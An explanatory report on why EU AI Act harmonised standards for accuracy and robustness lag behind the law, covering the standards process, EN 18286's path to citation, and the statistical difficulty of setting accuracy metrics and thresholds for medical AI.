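# Why technical standards for AI accuracy and robustness lag behind regulation

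## What do technical standards do in AI law?

A technical standard is a document, agreed by consensus in a recognised body, that sets requirements, test methods or vocabulary. European product law has relied on standards since the 1980s for toys, lifts and medical devices. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, does the same. It requires certain AI systems to be accurate and robust but relies on standards for most of the detail of how a company would show this, and the standards for accuracy and robustness are not finished.

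A company that develops software to flag possible lung cancers on chest X-rays and puts it on the market under its own name is a "provider" under the Act. Suppose that in the company's tests the software catches 94 of every 100 cancers and raises a false alarm for 8 of every 100 healthy patients. The Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure and no procedure for arriving at one. Whether 94 is appropriate depends on whose X-rays were used in the test, how advanced the cancers were, and whether the software is compared with a radiologist working alone, last year's software, or nothing at all.

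The company would have to submit its evidence to a notified body, an outside organisation with authority to check products before sale. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) explained in an FAQ that medical AI is high-risk under the Act if it is itself a medical device or a safety component, and if device law already requires a notified body. Device law requires one for classes IIa, IIb and III, which include software that informs a diagnosis, but not for the simplest devices in class I. The company's file would describe the training and test data, report the test results and add clinical evidence from the patients for whom it intends the software. MDCG also says that the Act requires testing against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. Because the company defines these itself, the notified body has to judge whether they are suitable as well as whether the software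 meets them, and another notified body reviewing a competitor's product may judge differently.

### Requirements in the law, details in the standard

The EU has divided the work this way since 1985. In a reply published by the European Ombudsman, the Commission recalled that the "New Approach" of that year confined legislation to "essential requirements" and left technical detail to harmonised standards. An essential requirement is a result that the law demands without saying how to reach it. A harmonised standard is a European standard that standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. This division suits legislators because a parliament can agree that a lift must not fall, but it is badly placed to specify the cable. In its 2025 request for standards, the Commission described Articles 9 to 15 as the essential requirements of the AI Act. They include risk management,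 data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

A standard gains special legal effect only when the Commission, having checked it against the Act, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal of the EU. Authorities must then presume that a system following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission describes this "presumption of conformity" as a shift in the burden of proof, because public authorities must now disprove conformity. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) observes that without standards, every provider has to devise its own proof of adequacy, and assessors have to weigh evidence that is hard to compare across providers. With a standard referenced in the Official Journal, the X-ray company could use a shared method that the Commission has already examined.

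Providers do not have to use the standard, however. They may demonstrate accuracy by any other method they can defend. Bisconti and Galisai stress that a provider that follows the standard must still comply with the law, because the presumption shifts only the burden of evidence. If the X-ray software followed a cited standard to the letter and then missed tumours at hospitals with older scanners, an authority could still act against the company, but the authority would have to make the case. The presumption also holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* page, so following a standard on record-keeping creates no presumption that a system meets the accuracy requirements.

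### What Article 15 requires

Under paragraph 1 on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must build high-risk AI systems so that they "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Accuracy here means how well a system performs its intended task, which is broader than the share of correct answers. Robustness means how well that performance holds up when inputs or conditions change.

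The rest of the article is more detailed on some points than others. Providers must declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use, so the X-ray company would have to print its 94 in 100, but this duty sets no minimum accuracy. On robustness, systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people or other systems interact with them. The article suggests backup and fail-safe plans, among other means. Systems that keep learning after sale need safeguards against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later inputs. Whoever writes the standard has to interpret both "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible", which set different tests.

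The article's third property, cybersecurity, concerns deliberate interference by outsiders. The article lists specific attacks, including the poisoning of training data and adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. Machine-learning researchers usually class adversarial examples under robustness, so legal and technical usage differ. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) compares the two vocabularies and interprets the legal terms "robustness" and "cybersecurity" as both requiring resilience against disruptions of performance.

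Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with metrology authorities (the bodies responsible for the science of measurement) and others. This strongly suggests that legislators knew those methods did not yet exist when they voted.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets some systems satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by meeting the EU's separate Cyber Resilience Act. No equivalent option exists for accuracy or robustness. The X-ray company could not use the cybersecurity option, because medical devices fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Another amendment may help it. By August 2027, the Commission must identify where existing product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act does, and in those cases these laws can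 take the place of parts of Articles 9 to 15.

These rules apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that are covered by a law in Annex I and need a third-party assessment. The duties start in December 2027 for Annex III uses and in August 2028 for regulated products, both later than legislators first planned. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. But a company that builds a hiring tool on a language model is the provider of a high-risk system, and Article 15 applies to the tool.

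### Who does the checking

The Act calls the check before sale a conformity assessment, and for most Annex III uses nobody outside the company takes part in it. The text on SpringLex, a site that reproduces EU legislation, prescribes "internal control" for points 2 to 8 of that annex, which cover education, hiring, credit scoring, policing, migration and other fields. The provider examines its own quality management and technical documentation, then declares that the system conforms. Authorities can inspect afterwards. A harmonised standard would matter a good deal here because it would be the only external yardstick applied before sale.

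Biometric systems, such as those for facial recognition, are the exception within Annex III. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* page, their providers can choose between internal control and a notified body, which reviews the quality management system and the technical documentation. VDE, the German electrotechnical association, notes that providers can choose internal control only if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards, or else common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission may adopt when suitable standards are missing.

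AI in regulated products follows the procedure of the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added. For the X-ray company, a single medical-device assessment will therefore also cover Article 15. The company can probably stay with its current notified body, because the European Parliament and Council let bodies designated under device law check the AI requirements too, provided they have shown certain competences. These bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act itself.

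Some product laws, such as the one on toys, let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it has applied harmonised standards throughout. When the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can skip the check only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering every requirement in Articles 8 to 15. If neither covers accuracy, for example, the manufacturer needs the outside check. Following standards is voluntary, but a company can lose its cheapest way to market when one is missing.

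### The committees

Three organisations make European standards in the legal sense: CEN, the European Committee for Standardization; CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering; and ETSI, which works on telecommunications. In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up an AI committee, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which is to write most of the standards that the AI Act needs. The Danish standards body runs its secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC. Experts join through their national standards bodies and come from large and small companies, universities, consumer groups and NGOs in more than 20 countries.

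The international counterparts of CEN and CENELEC are ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, whose joint committee on AI is SC 42. SC 42 is older than the European committee, JTC 21, and writes standards for a world market rather than to support a particular law. *CEN-CENELEC's Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) presented the new European committee partly as a way of supporting SC 42's work. The Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, and the similar Frankfurt Agreement between CENELEC and IEC, make this practical by allowing the European bodies to adopt an international standard whole or develop a text in parallel with their international counterparts. The Commission prefers international standards wherever they fit the Act.

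JTC 21 has published 18 documents and has 35 in development, according to a fact sheet on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. But publication requires much less than citation in the Official Journal. The *European Parliament's AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, found one harmonised standard for the Act and the rest still in development.

In May 2023, more than a year before the final text of the Act appeared, the Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards in ten areas. Accuracy and robustness were separate areas, alongside risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC accepted the request but missed the April 2025 deadline. JTC 21 then regrouped the ten areas into fewer documents. Its secretariat's slides, which circulated as the Council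 of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), list planned standards on risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment, but none with accuracy or robustness in its title. Both come under a broader "AI trustworthiness framework".

Drafting standards takes specialised skill. Bisconti and Galisai describe a controlled vocabulary in which "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. An annex to each harmonised standard maps its clauses to articles of the law. They warn that a vague mapping weakens the presumption of conformity and increases the risk of litigation.

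### Standards for organisations and standards for systems

EN 18286, on quality management, is the only standard that has completed the process. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to run a quality management system with written policies, control over each stage of development, documentation, and someone responsible for each task.

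EN 18286 is a process standard. An auditor can check whether the X-ray company has a procedure for testing its software, whether the records show that staff followed it, and whether anybody reviewed the results, without running the software. The standard changes rather little for Article 15, because a company can have exemplary procedures and still produce a mediocre classifier. *CEN-CENELEC's EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the announcement of the standard, nevertheless says that it "changes everything".

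A standard for the X-ray software's measured performance would have to specify which patients' images belong in the test set and how many, whether a missed cancer counts for more than a false alarm, and how much the results may vary from one run to the next. It would also have to set an acceptance threshold, the score the software must reach to count as good enough for its use. Process standards carry over fairly easily from one industry to another, and businesses have used general ones for decades, but performance standards carry over badly because so much in them depends on the task.

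Bisconti and Galisai doubt that a horizontal standard, one meant for all AI systems, can set acceptance thresholds, because a miss rate that is acceptable for content moderation would be too high for a tool that supports medical diagnosis. In their scheme, horizontal standards define how to test and what form the evidence takes, and separate standards for each sector set the thresholds. That seems right, but it leaves a problem for the X-ray company, because JTC 21's main standards are horizontal. Even after the committee finishes its work on accuracy and the Commission cites the result, the company may know how to measure and report its 94 in 100 but still have to persuade its notified body that 94 is enough.

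## How late are the AI Act's standards, and where does the time go?

The Commission's first deadline for the AI Act's standards was April 2025. As of early December 2026, nineteen months later, only EN 18286, on quality management, has legal effect. The standards on accuracy and robustness are further behind than most. Public records show no sign that either draft has reached public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. Several more stages follow.

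The timetable was tight from the start. The Commission made its first request for standards, M/593, on 22 May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, and gave the drafters 23 months. Nearly 14 of those months had passed by the time the final text of the law appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

CEN and CENELEC warned of "significant delays" in September 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). That decision, M/613, replaced the first request with one that matched the final Act and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. No draft written for the Act had entered public enquiry, which alone takes twelve weeks, so CEN and CENELEC could not have met the deadline even if every draft had been ready on the day of the decision. The date may have looked more realistic when officials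 chose it, since the Commission took sixteen months to finish the revision it had announced in February 2024.

People close to the committee expected delays. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), for which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) provides the secretariat, warned of them in April 2025 and predicted that drafts would enter public consultation one after another over the summer. The first draft did so at the end of October. The European Parliament's research note lists the missing standards among the reasons legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

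### From request to citation

A European standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. A harmonised standard takes longer to have its full effect because the Commission must also check it.

CEN and CENELEC have one month to accept or refuse a request. If they accept, the committee opens a work item for each document, with a title, a scope and a working group. National bodies have to approve the work item, which can take a few months. The document then gets a number beginning with "prEN", which marks a draft European standard and becomes "EN" on publication.

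Drafting has no fixed length but commonly takes a year or two. An editor circulates a text, experts comment on it, and the editor proposes an answer to each comment. Experts who disagree with an answer can ask the working group to reconsider it. These rounds can be short once a complete text exists. According to ETUC's February 2026 newsletter, the group drafting the standard on logging, transparency and human oversight accepted such requests until 4 January and dealt with them in meetings on 7 and 9 January.

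JTC 21 has been sending its finished AI Act drafts to the Commission before the public enquiry. The Commission can compare them with the annexes to its request, where it asks for testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. This early review is meant to catch problems while the committee can still change the text. The review has no usual length yet, because these are the first AI standards to go through it.

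The draft also needs an Annex ZA, which maps its clauses to articles of the law. Every candidate harmonised standard must have one, according to ETUC's November 2025 newsletter. Suppose a future accuracy standard has a clause on reporting test results, and Annex ZA links it to the duty to declare accuracy in the instructions for use. The X-ray company could then rely on the standard for how it reports its figure of 94 in 100. But if the annex links no clause to the duty to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, the company gets no presumption that 94 is enough.

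In the public enquiry, national bodies have twelve weeks to collect comments in their countries and vote. A draft passes only if enough of them support it and their countries represent a large enough share of the population. The working group then goes through the comments, which can take several months.

The formal vote comes next and normally lasts eight weeks. National bodies can accept or reject the text but can no longer ask for technical changes. Publication follows within a month or two, and each national body issues the standard under its own name. Finally, the Commission reviews the standard and has to adopt a formal decision to cite it, according to its reply to the European Ombudsman.

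### How EN 18286 got through

JTC 21's working group agreed unanimously on the draft of the quality-management standard on 14 October 2025, nearly 29 months after the first request. The enquiry opened on 30 October, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for *prEN 18286*, which at that time forecast publication at the end of January 2027.

The draft then failed its enquiry vote, even though the working group had been unanimous. ETUC reported that too few national bodies voted in favour, that those in favour represented too small a share of the population, and that the enquiry drew 1,288 comments. The project editor prepared an answer to every comment, and the group set aside five days in London, from 2 to 6 March 2026, for the answers that experts still disputed.

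CEN and CENELEC approved the revised text in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. A later catalogue entry for the standard shows that the formal vote closed on 11 June.

Publication followed in July, though sources give different dates. Digital Policy Alert's entry gives 12 July as the date of adoption. BSI, the British standards body, announced its own edition on 23 July in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC described the standard as published on 30 July. The European Parliament's note gives October, which is the month of the citation.

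The Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which Digital Policy Alert dates to 14 October 2026. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es.

Exactly one year passed between the working group's agreement and the citation. The draft waited about two weeks for the enquiry, which took twelve weeks. Comments and the formal vote took another twenty weeks, publication took one month, and citation took three months. Even with a failed vote, these later stages took far less time than the 29 months before them, but they were still too long for the original deadline. At this pace, a standard due for publication in April 2025 would have had to enter its enquiry in August 2024, the month the Act came into force.

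### The wait before the enquiry

The risk-management draft, prEN 18228, was harder to move from drafting to enquiry. It specifies how a provider should identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life, and how to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It is also relevant to accuracy, because the X-ray company would use it to decide how seriously to treat a missed cancer.

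By November 2025, ETUC reported, the working group had settled the disputed comments on the draft's definitions and on its requirements for the risk-management system, and was examining those on the risk-management process. The group finished in December and sent the text to the Commission. In *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, from late 2025, CEN-CENELEC expected the draft to follow EN 18286 into public enquiry "soon". The enquiry opened in May 2026, about five months after the group finished. For part of that time, a change to the draft's scope was awaiting approval. An enquiry of normal length would have ended in August, and in late October the European Parliament's note still listed the standard as in development.

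Other drafts waited longer for the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity group had shared its draft, prEN 18282, with the Commission by November 2025, and the Slovenian edition is dated 1 July 2026. National bodies usually issue such editions for the enquiry, so the gap was probably about eight months. The group working on logging, transparency and human oversight submitted its text in January 2026, and the German edition of the transparency part is dated January 2027.

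There is no public record of how much of this time the Commission spent reading and how much the committee spent rewriting, so the whole gap can't fairly be attributed to either. The delay matters for estimating when the accuracy and robustness standards will arrive, because a working group can finish a draft and still be most of a year away from the enquiry. EN 18286 was the exception, possibly because the Commission had seen earlier versions.

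A more mundane cause, translation, delayed the main draft standard for logging, ISO/IEC 24970, by two months without any dispute about its content. The draft is an international standard that Europe is developing in parallel. ISO registered the text for voting on 17 September 2025, but the vote did not open until 18 November because the text had to be translated first. The vote closed on 10 February 2026.

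### The October 2025 acceleration

By the autumn of 2025 both deadlines had passed, and the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, intervened twice. On 30 September they barred JTC 21 from starting new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry and the responsible working group had dealt with the comments.

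The second decision, from their meeting of 14 to 16 October, was more contentious. Its aim, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, was to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments". The boards also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without a formal vote if its public enquiry was positive.

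Some experts in the working groups objected. ETUC reported their concerns only in general terms, and said the chair of JTC 21 had drawn up an implementation plan with the working-group convenors and project leaders to take account of them. Their concern is understandable. An expert who had spent two years on a draft could find that a few colleagues were now writing it, and smaller organisations, which struggle to follow every meeting, would have less time to catch a change they disliked.

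CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary. They argued that the drafting group would consolidate texts, but the working groups would still see each draft and the public enquiry would remain open to every national body and stakeholder. They also cited JTC 21's record on participation, including its task group on inclusiveness.

That reply is more convincing on the drafting group than on the missing vote. If a draft passes its enquiry and skips the formal vote, CEN and CENELEC leave the enquiry comments for the next version of the standard. CEN-CENELEC promised that JTC 21 would begin preparing that version immediately after publication, but gave no date for finishing it. If EN 18286 had narrowly passed its enquiry, the boards' decision would have allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish it before addressing any of the 1,288 comments. Companies could then have relied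 on a text that many national bodies wanted to change.

The rule may also make a positive result less likely. A national body that broadly supports a draft but wants one serious correction now has a reason to vote against it, because a "no" keeps the text open to changes. There is no public evidence that this decided the vote on EN 18286, but the standard did not benefit from the shortcut and still went through a formal vote.

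Drafting seems to have sped up. By February 2026 ETUC reported that work had "accelerated significantly" since December, with the risk-management draft and both parts of the trustworthiness framework either at the Commission or about to go there. The drafts on dataset quality and bias management were further behind. After a three-day workshop in Delft in January, the group hoped to send both to the Commission by 15 June. The wait before the enquiry then used up most of the time saved in drafting.

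### What happened to accuracy and robustness

The Commission asked for accuracy and robustness as separate subjects, but JTC 21 at first put them in one document, prEN 18229-2. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body, gives the project's start date as 15 May 2025, about two weeks after the deadline for finished standards. Experts may well have begun writing earlier, since a project can be registered after drafting starts.

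At that stage, the document was to contain general requirements and "a method to contextualize those to specific stakeholders, domains or applications". By November 2025 the committee had approved a shorter scope, which covered "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" for accuracy and robustness, was not specific to any sector, and did not mention the method. The method may still be in the draft. If it is not, the X-ray company has lost the part that could have helped it turn a general rule about accuracy into a defensible figure for lung cancer.

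The joint draft nevertheless moved quickly that winter. ISS's Serbian record, *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*, shows that a comment period closed on 6 January 2026. The working group took requests for reconsideration until 27 January, discussed them on 28 and 30 January, and planned to send its final version to the Commission in February. At that point, accuracy and robustness were only slightly behind the rest of the framework.

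Six months later, the joint draft was missing from the selection of major drafts in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg fact sheet from July. The fact sheet lists prEN 18229-1 as logging, prEN 18229-2 as transparency and prEN 18229-3 as human oversight, but has no entry for accuracy or robustness. Both reappeared as new projects on 4 August 2026. DIN's pages for the two parts list accuracy as prEN 18229-4 and robustness as prEN 18229-5. They have consecutive work-item numbers and the same working group.

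The old number can still mislead buyers. DIN's current page for part 2 still has the title "Accuracy and robustness", but the summary below it mentions only transparency. The page offers a draft edition for sale, and a company that orders it for help with Article 15 will probably receive a document about transparency.

None of these project pages gives a reason for the split. Neither does *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry on the accuracy part from StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that supports standards experts. The most likely explanation is that JTC 21 wanted to match the request more closely. The framework's five parts now correspond one to one with five of the Commission's ten subjects, which should make each Annex ZA easier to write and check. Separate parts can also move at different speeds, so a dispute about accuracy no longer delays the part on logging. The split came after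 the planned submission to the Commission, whose comments may have prompted it, but no public document confirms this.

The split puts accuracy and robustness at a disadvantage, because they now have to go forward without the easier subjects. Neither DIN page offers a draft edition yet. The working group presumably still has its text from January 2026, so it need not start again. A complete draft was not enough, partly because it is hard to write one test of accuracy or robustness for every kind of system.

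Work on one part of what engineers call robustness, resistance to deliberate attacks, is further ahead. The cybersecurity draft, described in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, covers adversarial examples and the poisoning of training data, and it has probably been through its enquiry. The X-ray company has less guidance on ordinary changes, such as a hospital buying a new scanner.

JTC 21 is also working on narrower documents about evaluation. One of them, prEN 18281, covers computer vision and would suit the X-ray company better than a standard for all AI systems. The group expected a committee draft in November 2025, and the standard was still in development in July 2026.

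### Where each standard stands

The table follows the ten subjects in the Commission's request and gives the latest stage on public record as of early December 2026. Some drafts may have advanced since their last public entry.

| Subject requested | Main document | Latest known stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry opened May 2026; in development in October | European Parliament |
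| Datasets | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | Drafting; submission to the Commission planned for June 2026 | ETUC |
| Logging | ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry on ISO/IEC 24970 closed February 2026; prEN 18229-1 in development | Portail Qualité |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft edition dated January 2027, so enquiry probably open or about to open | DIN |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development | Portail Qualité |
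| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | New project since August 2026; no draft edition | DIN |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | New project since August 2026; no draft edition | DIN |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft edition dated July 2026, so enquiry probably held | CEN-CENELEC |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 | Digital Policy Alert |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development | Portail Qualité |

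CEN and CENELEC have missed their target of late 2026 for the full set of standards. The risk-management or cybersecurity standard could in principle still appear in the last few weeks of the year, but the accuracy and robustness standard cannot, because an enquiry opening now would run into late February. Even JTC 21's overview of the standards, a technical report started partly to help companies cope with the delays, was unfinished in July.

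The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, before most of this work can be finished. The Commission will presumably extend or replace it, as it did in 2025. Drafting can continue in the meantime, although the last revision took sixteen months.

EN 18286 took about eleven and a half months from the start of its enquiry to its citation, which gives a rough guide for the accuracy standard, prEN 18229-4. High-risk systems in Annex III, such as hiring tools, have to comply from 2 December 2027. To be cited by then at the same pace, prEN 18229-4 would have to enter its enquiry by about 18 December 2026, less than two weeks from now. If the draft passed at the first attempt and skipped both the comment stage and the formal vote, the enquiry could start as late as early May 2027. The X-ray company has more time, because the duties for regulated products start in August 2028. An enquiry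 in August 2027 could still produce a standard for it, but only around the time the company had to comply.

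## Why is accuracy hard to standardise?

A company could still be unsure whether its system is accurate enough even after an accuracy standard is finished. According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026), the answer depends on four choices: which metrics to use, how to weigh them, what data to measure them on, and what score to accept. Each choice has a technical part, which a standard can largely settle, but also involves a judgement about which errors matter most and to whom.

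The main example is software that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The X-ray company faces the same choices, but the problems are easier to see with melanoma because it is so rare in the general population.

### Choosing the metrics

Suppose 100,000 people have a skin check and 200 of them have melanoma. A program that answers "no" every time is right about the other 99,800, so 99.8% of its answers are correct even though it finds no cancer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention a real app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. The app may be very good, but we can't tell from that figure alone.

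A more useful detector might find 95% of the melanomas and clear 95% of the people who have none. A confusion matrix counts its right and wrong answers:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Melanoma** | 190 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) |
| **No melanoma** | 4,990 false positives (FP) | 94,810 true negatives (TN) |

ISO/IEC TS 4213, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), defines the common metrics in terms of these four counts. The next table gives these metrics for the 100,000 people and for a clinic that sees only referred patients, where 200 out of 1,000 have melanoma.

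| Metric | Meaning | Formula | Population | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are right | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 95% | 95% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of melanomas found | TP / (TP + FN) | 95% | 95% |
| Specificity | Share of people without melanoma cleared | TN / (TN + FP) | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 3.7% | 83% |
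| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 7% | 88% |

The detector is less accurate than the program that always answers "no". Its precision is also very low in the general population, where only 190 of its 5,180 alarms are correct. In the clinic, the same software also finds 190 melanomas but raises only 40 false alarms, so a patient with an alarm there very probably has cancer.

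A company could therefore advertise this detector as 95% accurate or as right in 83% of its alarms, and both figures would be correct. The 3.7% figure may be the most useful for a screening programme, because the false alarms send 4,990 healthy people for further examination. Fraud detection has the same difficulty, since most people do not commit fraud.

The AI Act requires providers to document their metrics and justify them for the system in question, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that neither the Act nor existing standards prescribe a metric for a given context or specify what form a justification should take. A standard for all AI systems could hardly name one metric. For a diagnostic system, it could instead require companies to report the whole confusion matrix and the share of patients with the disease, so that anyone could calculate other metrics from them.

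### Weighing one error against another

A detector of this kind usually gives each mole a score and flags those above a threshold. Suppose the developer raises the threshold, so that the detector finds 90% of melanomas and clears 99% of people without one. In the general population, false alarms fall from 4,990 to 998, but missed melanomas rise from 10 to 20. Accuracy still rises from 95% to 99%, precision from 3.7% to 15%, and F1 from 7% to 26%.

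Whether this is an improvement depends on how many false alarms are as bad as one missed melanoma. In the population, the stricter setting avoids 3,992 false alarms but misses ten more melanomas, which is about 400 false alarms avoided for each additional miss. Someone who thinks a missed melanoma is worse than 400 needless follow-up appointments would keep the original setting. In the clinic, the same change avoids 32 false alarms for ten more misses, or about three for each additional miss. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the stricter setting is better for the population and worse for the clinic.

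A metric can include this judgement by multiplying the penalty for a miss by a chosen factor. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that even this is controversial, because it assumes that a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service belong on the same scale. The objection is fair, but the common metrics already contain such a factor, so refusing to choose one doesn't avoid the problem. Plain accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, counts one miss as heavily as 499 false alarms in the general population but only four in the clinic. Few developers who report balanced accuracy are likely to have chosen either weight deliberately.

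Other summary scores have similar problems. A variant of F1 has a parameter, β, that shifts the balance between precision and recall, but not proportionally, so an assessor would struggle to infer the developer's priorities from the score. AUROC, another popular metric, is the probability that the detector gives a random melanoma a higher score than a random harmless mole. It covers all possible alarm settings, so it is the same for both settings here and can't help anyone choose between them.

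Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting each metric separately, which lets assessors and users see the trade-off. The Act already requires separate accuracy figures for particular groups of people but does not explicitly require them for particular kinds of error. A standard could add that requirement fairly easily, but the company would still have to decide how much sensitivity to give up for fewer false alarms.

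### Measuring on the right patients

Test results are useful only if the test data resemble the patients doctors will use the software on. ISO/IEC recommends this, saying that test data "should" be representative of the intended use. It reserves the stricter "shall" for a simpler rule, that no test sample may also be in the training data. An auditor can check for overlap by comparing files, but deciding whether a set of photographs represents a whole country's patients takes judgement.

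Software can get a misleadingly high score even when the developer follows the overlap rule. If a patient has ten photographs, the developer could train on nine and test on the tenth without reusing a file, and the software might recognise the patient's skin. ISO/IEC gives a similar example, in which a program meant to tell native from non-native Spanish speakers learns to recognise individual voices. Its solution is to use each person's data for either training or testing, but not both. The software could also score well by telling cameras apart, if the melanoma photographs came from hospital cameras and the photographs of harmless moles came from phones.

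Chance is a separate problem. A detector that finds ten melanomas out of ten may have had ten easy ones. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, give a formula that manufacturers use to plan tests in which the system may not miss a single case:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability)

Here n is the number of positive cases, and reliability corresponds to sensitivity. If the detector's true sensitivity were 95%, its chance of finding n melanomas in a row would be 0.95 to the power of n. This chance first falls below 5% at n = 59. To show a sensitivity of at least 95% with 95% confidence, a company therefore needs its detector to find 59 melanomas without a miss. If 200 people in 100,000 have melanoma, the company would have to examine about 29,500 unselected people to get 59 cases. Showing a sensitivity of at least 99% with the same confidence would take 299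 melanomas, or about 149,500 people.

Even a detector with a true sensitivity of 99% would fail the 59-case test about 45% of the time. The company can plan to allow one miss, but it then needs 93 melanomas, which means testing about 46,500 people. The X-ray company's figure of 94 in 100 is also imprecise. If it comes from a test with exactly 100 cancers, the software's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 88% to 97%.

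Collecting known melanomas from hospital archives is much cheaper than examining 29,500 people. But archived cases are probably more advanced on average than those a screening programme would find, and so easier to spot. Using the archive reduces the error due to chance but may introduce a bias that a larger sample would not remove. It also gives no direct estimate of precision, because the company decides how many harmless moles to add.

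Measuring accuracy separately for different groups requires many more cases. Four age bands, two sexes and three ranges of skin tone make 24 groups, so 59 melanomas per group adds up to 1,416. Finding that many would mean examining about 708,000 unselected people if melanoma were equally common in every group, and more in practice because it is rarer on dark skin. Developers often balance the test set for each characteristic separately instead. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that this can hide poor performance for people with a particular combination of characteristics, such as Black women.

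Finally, somebody has to decide which moles were melanomas. ISO/IEC notes that experts who label medical data can differ significantly, and suggests measuring how much they agree. If 5 in every 100 moles labelled as melanoma were harmless, a perfect detector would appear to have a sensitivity of 95%.

A standard can help a good deal with this choice by prescribing how to separate patients, calculate sample sizes, report uncertainty and document the labels. It can't make up for the rarity of melanomas. It would also be difficult for a horizontal standard to specify which groups need their own accuracy figures, because skin tone matters for photographs of moles and much less for chest X-rays.

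### Deciding what is good enough

Even if the company does all this and can show a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%, somebody still has to decide whether those figures are acceptable. The software could be compared with a doctor, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether that means an average doctor or the best one, and whether the software has to do better on every metric or just on one.

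The accuracy required also depends on the software's role. In one of their scenarios, a hospital offers high-risk patients a yearly check by a dermatologist. Software that replaces this check would have to outperform the dermatologist, whereas software that only supports general practitioners in seeing other patients could be acceptable with a lower score. Software should arguably meet a higher standard than doctors, because patients may find its decisions harder to contest. When software does something that nobody did before, the company has no existing performance to compare it with and must judge directly how much harm is tolerable.

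Uncertainty complicates the decision further. If the threshold were a sensitivity of 90%, the X-ray software would pass with its 94 in 100. But if the whole plausible range had to be above 90%, the software would fail, because the range starts at about 88%.

A standard could settle that last point with a simple rule. It could also require companies to fix their metrics and thresholds before they see the test results, so that they can't pick a flattering threshold. With both rules, notified bodies would at least be comparing similar evidence. But patients, doctors and health insurers could reasonably disagree about how many needless biopsies are worth one earlier diagnosis, because that is a question about values.

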